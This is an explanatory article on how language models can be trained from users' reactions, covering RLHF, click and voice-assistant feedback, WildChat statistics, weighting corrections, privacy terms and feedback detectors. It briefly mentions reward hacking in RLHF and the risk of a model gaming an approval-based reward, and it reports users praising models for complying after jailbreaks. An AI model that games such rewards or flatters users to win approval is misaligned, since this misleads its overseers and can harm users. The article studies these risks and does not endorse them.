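# Learning from user reactions: how a model can infer that an output was unwanted

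## How models learn from human judgement, and where user reactions come in

Learning from user reactions means improving an AI model with evidence from the people who use it. A reaction is anything a user does or writes after an output that may bear on its quality, such as a complaint, a rephrased request, a thumbs-down or an abandoned conversation. Everyday conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are full of such reactions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically discard them and train on data collected for the purpose.

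In one short example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer as YES or NO. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet. The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The user doesn't give a corrected answer or a score, and objects only to the extra words, not to the YES. A human reader can work this out by comparing the complaint with the request and the model's answer. Training has to teach the model the same lesson, but it could instead push the model towards answering NO, or towards giving one-word answers to every yes-or-no question. A one-word answer would serve the next user badly if they asked whether two medicines are safe together and needed to hear about the dose.

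### Correcting a reply and changing the model

A language model computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. Billions of numbers called weights determine these probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

A user can get a better answer without the model being trained further. After the complaint about YES or NO, the software passes the whole conversation, including the complaint, to the model as text to continue, and the next reply will probably be the single word. Researchers call this in-context learning. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that current models are often good at it and can frequently work out from an error report which part of their own code was at fault. But the model's weights don't change,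 so the next person who asks about water, or the same user in a new conversation, may get the same unwanted sentence.

An operator can carry a correction into later conversations by keeping notes on a user and adding them to later prompts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this alongside training, using a written summary of each user's preferences drawn from past conversations. Such notes change the prompt but not the model itself. In training, learning from user reactions means changing the model lastingly, so that later conversations go better without anyone repeating the complaint.

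### The usual sequence of training

A model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. For example, given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

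Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of requests with good replies. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally mask the user's side of each conversation so that the model learns to produce replies, not requests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training recipe from Amazon, used 9.01 million examples containing 44.5 billion tokens. Masking user messages, system instructions and tool output left 60.8 per cent of those tokens to count towards training. A user's complaint in such data is only context for the next reply and does not mark the previous one as bad. Lambert notes that some developers train on every assistant turn in a conversation. The model would then imitate both the sentence the user objected to and the correction.

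Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model generates its own replies, each reply gets a numerical score called the reward, and training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from a check, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Nobody can write such a check for a tactful email, so developers use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would score an output. Reinforcement learning with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

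Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same request, with one marked as better. The reward model scores each output, and the first score minus the second, *d*, gives the probability that a person would prefer the first output, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Because only the difference matters, the reward model learns which of two replies people favour, even though both may be wrong. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is often only the better of those available.

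OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern of fine-tuning a model, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. Lambert puts it at roughly 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown longer. Rufus-Air has eight stages, starting with fine-tuning, followed by six rounds of reinforcement learning for particular skills (reasoning, coding, following instructions and three kinds of work with tools) and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues chose that order largely by the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way the designers did not intend. They judged the risk greatest where a judge scores open-ended replies, so they kept that stage separate and put it last. The model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts still rose from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent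 in that stage. A reward built from users' approval would carry a similar risk, because it would be useful where there is no other way to check a reply, and the lack of a check would leave it open to gaming.

### Bought judgements and found ones

Most human judgements in this kind of training have been curated labels, which recruited annotators produce under written guidelines. In Lambert's account, the developer and a vendor agree on a detailed document of instructions, priorities and corner cases. Annotators then compare answers, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which trainers usually reduce to a choice between the two. The data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. Models have taken over part of this work. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation, and Lambert reports that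 model-written text has largely replaced human writing as fine-tuning material, though leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Users also give judgements, through explicit ratings and implicit feedback. They give explicit ratings on purpose through a control, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies shown side by side. Lambert notes that some products train on these ratings, while others only use them to compare models. Implicit feedback is evidence contained in ordinary behaviour, such as a rephrased request or an undone edit. The richest source is the follow-up message, the user's next message after a model's reply. For example, a user who writes "I said YES or NO only" is trying to get an answer and isn't thinking about training a model.

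Implicit feedback seldom comes in the form that training needs. Jin and colleagues convert it into preference pairs by having a model rewrite the criticised reply in light of the user's message, then treating the rewrite as better than the original. In the water example, "YES" would be preferred to "YES, water is wet." This method doesn't need an annotator to compare the replies, but the user never sees the rewrite, so the preference is inferred and can only be as good as the rewriting model's interpretation of the complaint.

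It also matters which model wrote the reply that the user complained about. On-policy data is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained, so it shows the mistakes that model makes now. (Lambert points out that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for output from the same family of models.) Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen and Olmo models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so a complaint in that data may be about a mistake that the model being trained never made.

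### From search clicks to coding agents

Learning from user reactions is older than chatbots. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, noted that searchers rarely give feedback when asked, but search engines can easily log their clicks. A click supports a comparison between results, though it does not prove that a page is relevant, since people mostly look at the top of the list. Someone who reads down the results and clicks the third but not the second probably preferred the third, and Joachims trained a ranking function on pairs of that kind. After a couple of hundred training examples, it served one particular group of users better than Google did.

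Users of voice assistants gave a different clue when they repeated a command. When Alexa heard "play maj and dragons" and found no such artist, some customers gave up and others tried again with "play imagine dragons". Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, collected three months of anonymised logs from millions of Alexa customers and split them into sessions in which commands were at most 45 seconds apart. They counted a session as a failure if the customer interrupted with something like "stop" or abandoned it after an error, and as a success otherwise. They used the sequences of commands to calculate which rewording was most likely to make a failed request succeed, and Alexa then substituted that rewording for every customer. In live tests, this cut the failure rate on the affected requests by more than 30 per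 cent. The system stored the substitutions in a table that was refreshed daily, and the speech and language models stayed the same.

Counting every quiet ending as a success overestimates how often the system succeeds, since people also go quiet when they lose patience. A later Alexa paper, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), addresses another problem that arises once the system rewrites requests. Customers then react to the rewritten version, so each round of learning changes the evidence for the next, and a system that doesn't account for this makes more errors over time.

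*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment: Feed Yourself, Chatbot!* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to open conversation. A bot made small talk and estimated how satisfied its partner was after each of the partner's messages. If the estimate was above a threshold, the partner's message became a new example for the bot to imitate. If it was below, the bot apologised, asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on everything it had gathered.

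The researchers tested the bot on conversations between humans, where it had to pick the real next message out of 20 candidates. When the bot was trained on 20,000 human conversation examples, adding the gathered material raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent. With the full set of about 131,000 examples, the gain was only 1.6 points (from 44.7 to 46.3 per cent). Answers to the bot's question helped the most per example. Adding 20,000 of them helped about as much as adding 60,000 imitated messages, although nearly half the answers would have sounded odd if the bot had repeated them word for word. Accuracy rose by a further 0.4 points when the researchers retrained the bot halfway through and used the improved version to collect the second half of the answers, a small advantage for data closer to on-policy.

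Detecting dissatisfaction was fairly easy. A classifier trained on only 1,000 rated exchanges scored 0.84 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the exchanges it flagged were correct with how many cases it caught. Asking for help whenever the bot was unsure of its own reply scored 0.56 at best. Approval was much harder to use. When Hancock and colleagues also trained the bot on its own replies, keeping only those with a favourable satisfaction estimate, accuracy fell from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent. A user's apparent satisfaction was therefore not evidence that the bot should imitate the reply.

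Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to assistants. The "users" were paid crowdworkers, who could be expected to answer when a bot asked for advice. Also, both sides play the same role in small talk, so a bot can reuse what its partner says. An assistant's role differs from its user's, so it shouldn't learn to answer a question about water with a user's message such as "I said YES or NO only."

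Today's assistants have less need to stop and ask, because the model that wrote a poor reply can often interpret the complaint and write a better reply itself. Jin and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues both build on this ability. Users of coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their behalf, also react by pasting in error messages, interrupting the work or reverting edits. An error message shows fairly precisely what went wrong, but a reverted edit is harder to interpret because it comes with no explanation and the user may just have changed plans.

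## What user reactions offer that paid labels do not, and what they lack

Paid annotators score answers to other people's requests. They have written instructions and time to read, but no use for the answers. Users react to answers they asked for and usually have to act on, for example by sending the email or running the code. But users have no instructions, and nobody has checked whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

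### Judging one's own request

Search engineers compared these two kinds of evidence before chatbots became common. Expert judgements of search results are expensive, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) describes two further weaknesses. Experts can't read every document, so they grade only the most promising ones, and training typically treats the rest as irrelevant. Experts also have to guess what searchers meant. Someone who types "mercury" may want the planet, the metal or the singer, so an assessor has to estimate how many searchers want each before grading a page. Clicks avoid much of this guesswork because each searcher clicks with their own purpose in mind. Paying experts is hardly possible for searches of one person's files or a company's internal pages.

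Users leave even more unsaid in chatbot requests. A tenant who asks for a firmer letter to the landlord knows what was in the last three letters, while an annotator sees only the request. Jin and colleagues argue that annotated data records annotators' opinions and rules of thumb in an artificial setting, not what people want when they need something. In one of their examples, a user asked for "a 2000 word essay", got one that was too short and replied "i said 2000 + word". The first message had no plus sign, so an annotator might have passed an essay of 1,900 words, but the complaint shows this user meant 2,000 words as a minimum.

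Users may also find out whether an answer works, because they run a program that an annotator might only read and judge plausible. GitHub first built the models for Copilot, its coding assistant, from public code and hand-written samples. It then added records of how Microsoft employees used Copilot, and reported that programmers accepted more of its suggestions in several languages. GitHub's announcement gave no figures, and accepting a suggestion is itself a user reaction, so the result doesn't establish that the code was better.

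Reactions are also cheap and quick to collect. Paid annotations take weeks to arrive, whereas a product can log a complaint moments after the reply that caused it, and the number of reactions grows with use rather than with the labelling budget. They also reflect changes in what users ask for. When a tax form is revised, users start asking about the new version at once, while annotation teams first have to notice the change and write prompts about it. The low cost applies only to collection, though, since someone still has to find the reactions in the logs and work out what they mean.

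### What users write in WildChat

Jin and colleagues measured how often users give this kind of evidence in WildChat, which holds over a million conversations. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort every user message after the first in each conversation. Of all user messages, 27.07 per cent were opening requests and 40.40 per cent were new requests, meaning a different topic or a substantially different task. Another 26.51 per cent were re-attempts with feedback, 4.77 per cent repeated a request without adding anything, and 1.25 per cent were praise. Excluding opening requests, which have no earlier reply to react to, re-attempts with feedback make up about 36 per cent of messages. After the fifth turn, they make up 83.15 per cent of user messages. Re-attempts with feedback are also shorter than opening requests, averaging 272 characters against 725.

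The share of messages that object to a reply is probably lower than 26.51 per cent, because GPT-4o was instructed to count any "revised prompt" as a re-attempt with feedback. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, gets an answer, and then asks how the different social classes there see it. Jin and colleagues take the second question as a sign of what the first answer should have covered, but it could equally be a satisfied user's next question.

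Praise is rare, with about one message of praise for every 21 re-attempts with feedback. Jin and colleagues explain that satisfied users often just leave. Praise also does not always mean the reply was good. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people compare anonymous models. From each, they took 1,000 user messages whose replies drew praise, 1,000 whose replies drew negative feedback and 1,000 at random. In both collections, an automatic scorer rated the messages that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these messages and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request.

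The requests that led to praise were the best written of the three groups in WildChat but the worst written in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many of them were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to do what its developer has forbidden). An annotator following safety guidelines would give low ratings to the replies that users praised after a jailbreak.

Real conversations cover a wide range of requests. Jin and colleagues drew 500 examples each from their own WildChat training data and from two widely used sets of annotated preferences, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. They converted each request and the conversation before it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then averaged the cosine distance between pairs of embeddings, which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.865 for WildChat, 0.848 for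 HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH-RLHF. WildChat is clearly more varied than HH-RLHF, but its lead of 0.017 over HelpSteer2 is small for samples of this size, so a well-chosen annotated set may come close to the variety of real use.

User data can also be varied without being representative. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and many people on the LMSYS site had come to test models. A company that logs its own product avoids this problem, but it still gets no further reactions from people who tried the product and gave up.

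### What annotators can supply

A developer can choose what paid annotators judge, including requests that few users make, such as questions about nerve agents, and replies that no user complained about. It can also ask an annotator to choose between two replies to the same request, which gives a preference pair directly. A thumbs-down applies to a single reply and doesn't show whether a better one was possible. For example, a user might ask for next week's lottery numbers and vote down an honest refusal, even though no other reply would have served them better. Products can ask users to choose between two replies, but that interrupts them.

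Comparisons inferred from behaviour also have gaps. Joachims and colleagues point out that pairs made from clicked and skipped search results, as in Joachims's 2002 method, can only contradict the displayed order, so they never provide evidence that, for example, the second result was rightly placed above the third. A ranking function trained on these pairs therefore tends to reverse the list unless its designers add a correction.

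Annotators share written guidelines, while each user applies their own standard. Jin and colleagues examined the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 49.9 per cent favoured expansive replies and 36.0 per cent concise ones. Expert-level answers suited 59.8 per cent, while 24.1 per cent wanted answers a beginner could follow. One user can therefore sincerely give a long reply a thumbs-up and another give the same reply a thumbs-down. This disagreement is useful for adapting replies to each user, as Jin and colleagues set out to do, but does little to settle whether a reply is accurate.

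Users' lack of expertise is harder to make up for. A developer can hire nurses to judge medical replies, test the nurses on cases with known answers and have a second nurse repeat some of the work. Users who ask what dose of a medicine is safe usually don't know the answer. They can tell whether the reply was clear and polite, but they may thank the model for a wrong number. User reactions are therefore more informative when users can test the answer themselves, as with code, than when they have to take it on trust. Annotators can also fall for a persuasive wrong answer, but a developer can measure how often they do by planting known errors.

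Developers can get curated labels on real requests by having trained reviewers judge the replies. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it, reviewers read a subset of users' chats, assess whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. The reviewers still have to guess what each user was trying to do.

### Thirty-six votes on a thousand replies

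Most users don't rate replies, and those who do are not a random sample, so their votes can mislead. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad. If users vote down 10 per cent of the bad replies, vote up 2 per cent of the good ones and never vote the wrong way, the model gets 20 downvotes and 16 upvotes. More than half of the votes are negative, although 80 per cent of the replies are good.

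| | Replies | Votes | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 16 up | 784 |
| Bad | 200 | 20 down | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 964 |

Of the 36 votes, 20 are negative, so 56 per cent of the rated replies look bad, although only 20 per cent of all replies are. Missing votes are no better a guide. Of the 964 unrated replies, 180 are bad, or about 19 per cent, almost the same as the share among all replies. A developer who treated a missing vote as approval would count nine out of ten bad replies as good.

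A developer who knows how often users vote on good and bad replies can easily correct for the difference. Dividing the 20 votes down by 0.10 gives 200 bad replies, and dividing the 16 votes up by 0.02 gives 800 good ones. But the developer sees only the votes, and the same 36 would also result from 500 good and 500 bad replies if users voted up 3.2 per cent of the good ones and voted down 4 per cent of the bad ones. More traffic doesn't help, because ten times as many replies would produce 200 votes down and 160 up, and both explanations would still fit.

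### Weighting each judgement by its chance of being seen

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for missing judgements by dividing the value of each observed judgement by its propensity, which is the probability of observing it. Suppose a judgement has the value *v* and reaches the developer with probability *p*. If the developer counts it as *v* / *p* when it arrives and as zero when it doesn't, the judgement adds *p* × (*v* / *p*) = *v* on average. The weighted total is therefore right on average, even though most judgements never arrive. For this to work, *p* must be above zero for every judgement that matters, and the developer must be able to work *p* out from things it can observe.

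Joachims and colleagues used this method to correct for people's tendency to look mostly at the top of a list of search results. In their basic model, a searcher clicks on a result after looking at it and finding it relevant, and the chance of looking depends only on its position. To score a new ordering of the results, they add up *k* / *p* over all the recorded clicks, where *k* is the rank that the new ordering gives the clicked result and *p* is the chance that the searcher looked at the position where the result originally appeared. A lower total means that relevant results are nearer the top. If one searcher in ten looks at the tenth result, a click there counts ten times as much as a click on a result that everyone sees.

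A search engine can estimate the propensities with a small experiment. Before showing a list, it swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen position. The same document then appears sometimes at the top and sometimes further down, and the difference in its clicks measures the effect of position. If it gets 30 clicks per 100 searches at the top and 6 in tenth place, tenth place gets a fifth as much attention as the top. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. By the 21st position, attention had fallen to about 12 per cent of its level at the top.

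They then trained one ranking function on weighted clicks from that engine and another on unweighted clicks. The weighted one significantly outperformed the engine's existing hand-tuned ranking. They also simulated clicks using queries that people had graded by hand. In these simulations, the unweighted version hardly improved with more data, because its errors came from bias rather than a shortage of clicks. The weighted version approached the quality of a ranking function trained on all the hand-made grades, even though about a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results.

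Weighting did worse than no weighting on small sets of clicks, because a few heavily weighted clicks can throw the result off. In the voting example, each thumbs-up stands for 50 good replies, so a single extra one would move the estimate from 800 to 850. Joachims and colleagues limit this by setting a minimum value for *p*, which makes the results steadier but brings back some bias. They also found that rough propensities still helped as long as the errors made small values too large, but errors that made small values even smaller could do harm.

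Votes are harder to correct for bias than clicks. A search engine logs the position of each result and can change it to measure the effect on clicks. Whether someone votes depends on how annoyed they are, whether they are in a hurry and whether they noticed a mistake. Joachims and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to star ratings, where people choose what to rate. The system knows which items have a rating, whereas a missing click doesn't show whether the searcher looked at the result. But the system can still only partly observe why people rate an item or stay silent.

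Even a good estimate of response rates leaves two problems. First, if nobody who receives a certain wrong dose can recognise it as wrong, the chance of a thumbs-down is zero, and there is no vote to weight. Second, users may prefer the wrong answer. In theory, the search method could find the best ranking despite mistaken clicks, as long as people who saw a result clicked on it more often when it was relevant. The equivalent condition for votes fails when a flattering error pleases more people than the correct answer.

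Paid labels can supply part of what user reactions lack. In the voting example, annotators could judge a random sample of all the replies, including those without votes. If they found about a fifth of the sample bad, the developer could estimate that roughly 200 of the thousand replies were bad, and that 20 downvotes meant a response rate of about 10 per cent. Response rates probably differ between coding and medical questions, or between languages, so each would need its own sample. The annotators would also have to read conversations from people who never gave feedback.

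### What users have agreed to

Annotators know that they are producing training data, but what happens to users' words depends on a company's terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them the versions in force in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence was a notice in the chatbot, since its written policies did not mention the practice. Collecting chats to improve models was still widespread in September 2026, when *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as doing so.

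Users who rate a response can share more than the rating, even if they have opted out of having their chats used to improve models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if ChatGPT users opt out of training and later press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Gemini users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity to stop Google from using their future chats to improve its models. If they then send feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and content from connected apps. Human teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

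Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out similar terms for ratings. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. King and colleagues class this as an opt-out because users take part by default. When a user presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train on it. It keeps chats for only 30 days when the user has declined training. GitHub's terms also cover ordinary behaviour. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on the suggestions that individual Copilot subscribers accept or modify, unless they opt out.

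Business customers get more protection. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, and GitHub leaves its business plans out of the programme. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get by default the privacy that consumers must ask for or cannot get. The training data therefore largely lacks reactions from people using AI at work under a company contract and from consumers who opted out, who may well have the most sensitive questions.

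Collecting less of each conversation would protect users, but it would also make their reactions harder to interpret. The complaint "I said YES or NO only" can't be understood without the request and the reply. Someone may vote down a reply about a rash because of medicines they listed ten messages earlier. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV whose conversation also reveals that they caught it from injecting drugs. Even with the name removed, the details in such a chat may be enough to identify the person. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from the material.

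Consent is also weak in other ways. People seldom read privacy policies, and King and colleagues had to piece together OpenAI's practices from six documents. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, although children cannot legally consent. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, Google cites its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using chats to improve its models, and relies on consent only for certain features, such as the use of audio recordings. Companies can also use chats for purposes other than improving replies. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a policy under which Meta collects users' prompts and their feedback on its AI. The policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, even if that user has never opened the chatbot.

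Deleting a chat has limited effect. If Google's reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, but deleting it does not change a model already trained on it.

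## Finding signs of displeasure in what users do and write

A chat log records messages, clicks and timings. To find users' reactions in it, a developer has to decide what counts as a sign of displeasure and then build a detector (a program or model that finds those signs).

### What people do

People talking to a smart speaker have no button for showing displeasure, so engineers working on voice assistants had to study behaviour early on. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists the signs available to Amazon's Alexa team. Customers stop or cancel what the assistant is doing, talk over its answers, or leave a conversation unfinished. They also rephrase requests, express frustration, or begin the next command with "no" or "I said". The system's own records add to this evidence, for example when Alexa gives no response or a stock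 reply such as "I don't know that one."

Users of chatbots and coding agents can also react in other ways, such as editing a draft or undoing a change to a file. All of these signs can have causes other than displeasure.

| What the user does | What it suggests | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a reply halfway | The reply was wrong or too long | The user had already read what they needed |
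| Interrupts an agent at work | The agent was about to make a mistake | The user remembered something to add |
| Abandons the conversation | The user gave up | The user got the answer and left |
| Repeats the request | The reply missed the point | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Edits the output | The output had errors or the wrong tone | The user is adding a name the model couldn't know |
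| Undoes a change | The change broke something | The user was comparing two designs |
| Switches to another model | The first model wasn't good enough | The user had reached a usage limit |
| Deletes accepted code later | The code was faulty | The team dropped the feature |

The user's next action often helps to decide between the two explanations. A programmer who halts a coding agent and writes "wrong folder" is pointing out a mistake, while one who writes "also update the tests" is only adding to the job. If the programmer says nothing and finishes the work by hand, the agent's developer can compare the agent's code with the programmer's, but won't know why the programmer took over.

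Interruptions also depend on how closely people are watching. Someone who reads every step can stop an agent within seconds, while someone who has gone to lunch has to undo the finished work later. The same mistake would therefore appear in the log as an interruption for one user and an undo for the other. A developer who counted only interruptions would conclude that the agent did worse for attentive users.

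Code that survives is better evidence of a good suggestion than code that a programmer accepted, since people often accept a suggestion in order to fix it. The makers of the code editor Cursor use this evidence in training. It is hard to decide how long to wait before checking. Ten minutes may be too soon for anyone to have run the code, but after three months much of it will be gone for reasons unrelated to its quality, and some bad code will remain because nobody has looked at it.

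Park and colleagues dealt with innocent explanations by looking for requests that repeatedly went wrong. They worked on the part of Alexa that interprets commands, which might recognise "Play a song by Taylor Swift" as a request for music with Taylor Swift as the artist. An automatic tool first tagged each command in the logs according to whether the customer seemed dissatisfied. The researchers then trained a model to predict these tags from the information Alexa had when it interpreted the command, and kept only the cases in which the model confidently predicted dissatisfaction. The model can learn to predict dissatisfaction if many customers cut off the answer to the same kind of question, but it can't predict from a command that a customer will cut Alexa off because the doorbell rings, so that case should drop out.

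A second model predicted how Alexa should have interpreted the failed commands. Park and colleagues trained it on cases where customers rephrased a failed command and then got what they wanted. They assumed that the interpretation of the successful wording was also right for the failed one. The model could then suggest interpretations for failed commands that nobody had rephrased.

The researchers used these corrections to improve Alexa's interpretations, then compared the new interpretations with the old ones on 2,000 commands, 200 from each of ten areas. The new interpretation was better in 367 cases and worse in 196, and nearly all the others were ties. Knowledge questions improved the most, with 77 better and 25 worse. The improvement was statistically significant in five of the ten areas.

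This approach removes accidental interruptions but not habitual ones. If people routinely cut off the weather forecast once they have heard today's temperature, the interruption is easy to predict even though the forecast was fine.

### What people write

Written complaints usually contain more information than a press of the stop button. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divide feedback in follow-up messages into five types, four of them negative. To illustrate them, suppose someone who likes runny yolks asks how long to boil an egg, and the model answers "twelve minutes". The last column shows how many cases of each type the researchers found in real conversations.

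| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "How many minutes for an egg with a runny yolk?" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, that's hard-boiled. I wanted soft-boiled." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that from when the water starts to boil?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

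One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one turn and excluded those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. A second person labelled part of the same material. The two labellers' Cohen's kappa for whether feedback was present was 0.65, where 0 means they agreed only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agreed. When both saw feedback, they chose the same type 79 per cent of the time.

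The types differ in how much information they give a developer. A correction includes at least part of the right answer, while "That's incorrect" only marks a failure. A rephrased request may not mention the failure, so a detector has to compare it with the earlier request to recognise it as feedback. Older work also had a category for users who ignore an error and carry on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left it out because it can't be recognised unless someone has already marked the error.

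People seem to give chatbots more feedback than they used to. Earlier researchers found only 11 cases of negative feedback in 100 conversations with the small-talk bot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019, even though the bot had made 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. But the people who talked to the 2019 bot were paid crowdworkers, who also had less reason to insist on a good answer.

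Requests for clarification are the hardest type to classify. In one conversation, a user said they were interested in how the model worked, got a short description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" An automatic detector flagged this as a request for clarification, but the researchers had read it as a new question, though they accept that the case is debatable. Other researchers treat similar messages as positive. *BoRP* (2026) uses a machine-generated scale of user acceptance from 1 to 5, on which insults and sarcasm score 1, an in-depth follow-up question scores 4 and warm praise scores 5. Counting requests for clarification as negative raises the number of negative cases from 68 to 92 out of the 101.

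*Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) shows which kinds of follow-up are associated with poor answers. The researchers watched people use the conversational search engine of Naver, a South Korean search company, for tasks such as buying a dishwasher for about $500. From 250 exchanges, they listed seven motives for sending another message and eleven things people do in it. GPT-4 then applied the list to 2,061 exchanges from the live service. Trained evaluators had separately rated how well the answers met users' needs.

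Answers got lower ratings when the user then restated their request, removed or replaced a condition, or criticised the answer. In the dishwasher task, "no, a countertop one" would replace a condition. Users tended to restate their request after answers with too little information, and to react to the answer itself after ones that the evaluators found less trustworthy. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who asked for additional information were generally satisfied but needed more detail, which supports treating at least some follow-up questions as signs of progress.

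These results are only a rough guide. GPT-4 matched the researchers' labels 74 per cent of the time for motives and 71 per cent for actions, so more than a quarter of the labels may be wrong. The ratings came from outsiders, not from the people who had asked the questions. The researchers also dropped 239 exchanges in which the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted or judged that the engine had failed completely. This probably removed some of the angriest follow-up messages.

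Even a clear correction may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Other people who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. The researchers used a model to check the negative feedback they had collected, and it classified only 47.9 per cent as feedback that should apply to everyone making the same request. A human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of these classifications.

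### Testing a detector on whole conversations

Detecting feedback by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving language models a description of the five types and asking them to find examples. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, on the conversations they had already labelled. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were among the 101 cases they had found by hand. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 43 per cent, and its recall (the share of real cases that it found) was 58 per cent. It put only 38 of those 58 in the right category and never used the category for errors pointed out without a correction, but it didn't confuse praise with complaints. The researchers then ran it on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and collected 173,859 examples of feedback, about 15 negative for every positive one.

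To test how well detection works when a model has to label every follow-up message in a conversation, Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations in full, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They used the same five types and a label for no feedback. Two of them annotated roughly 54 of the conversations, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact type. Five messages belonged to more than one type. For example, one user wrote that the answer was good and asked the model to continue from step 17, which combined praise with a complaint that the answer was incomplete.

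Feedback was very common in these conversations, especially later on. The figures below exclude one LMSYS conversation that the researchers removed because of a labelling error.

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

The counts don't add up exactly to the totals in the same paper, so small differences between them mean little. The LMSYS conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so they contain more of it than usual. The WildChat conversations were a random sample of only 34, so a few long ones could account for many of the later messages. Late messages also come mostly from people who still want something.

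The detector was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with a new prompt that included examples. In the easy setting, its input was only a request, a reply and a follow-up message. It recognised feedback in 81.1 per cent of cases, up from 41.4 per cent with the older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Every follow-up message in this setting contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have scored 100 per cent.

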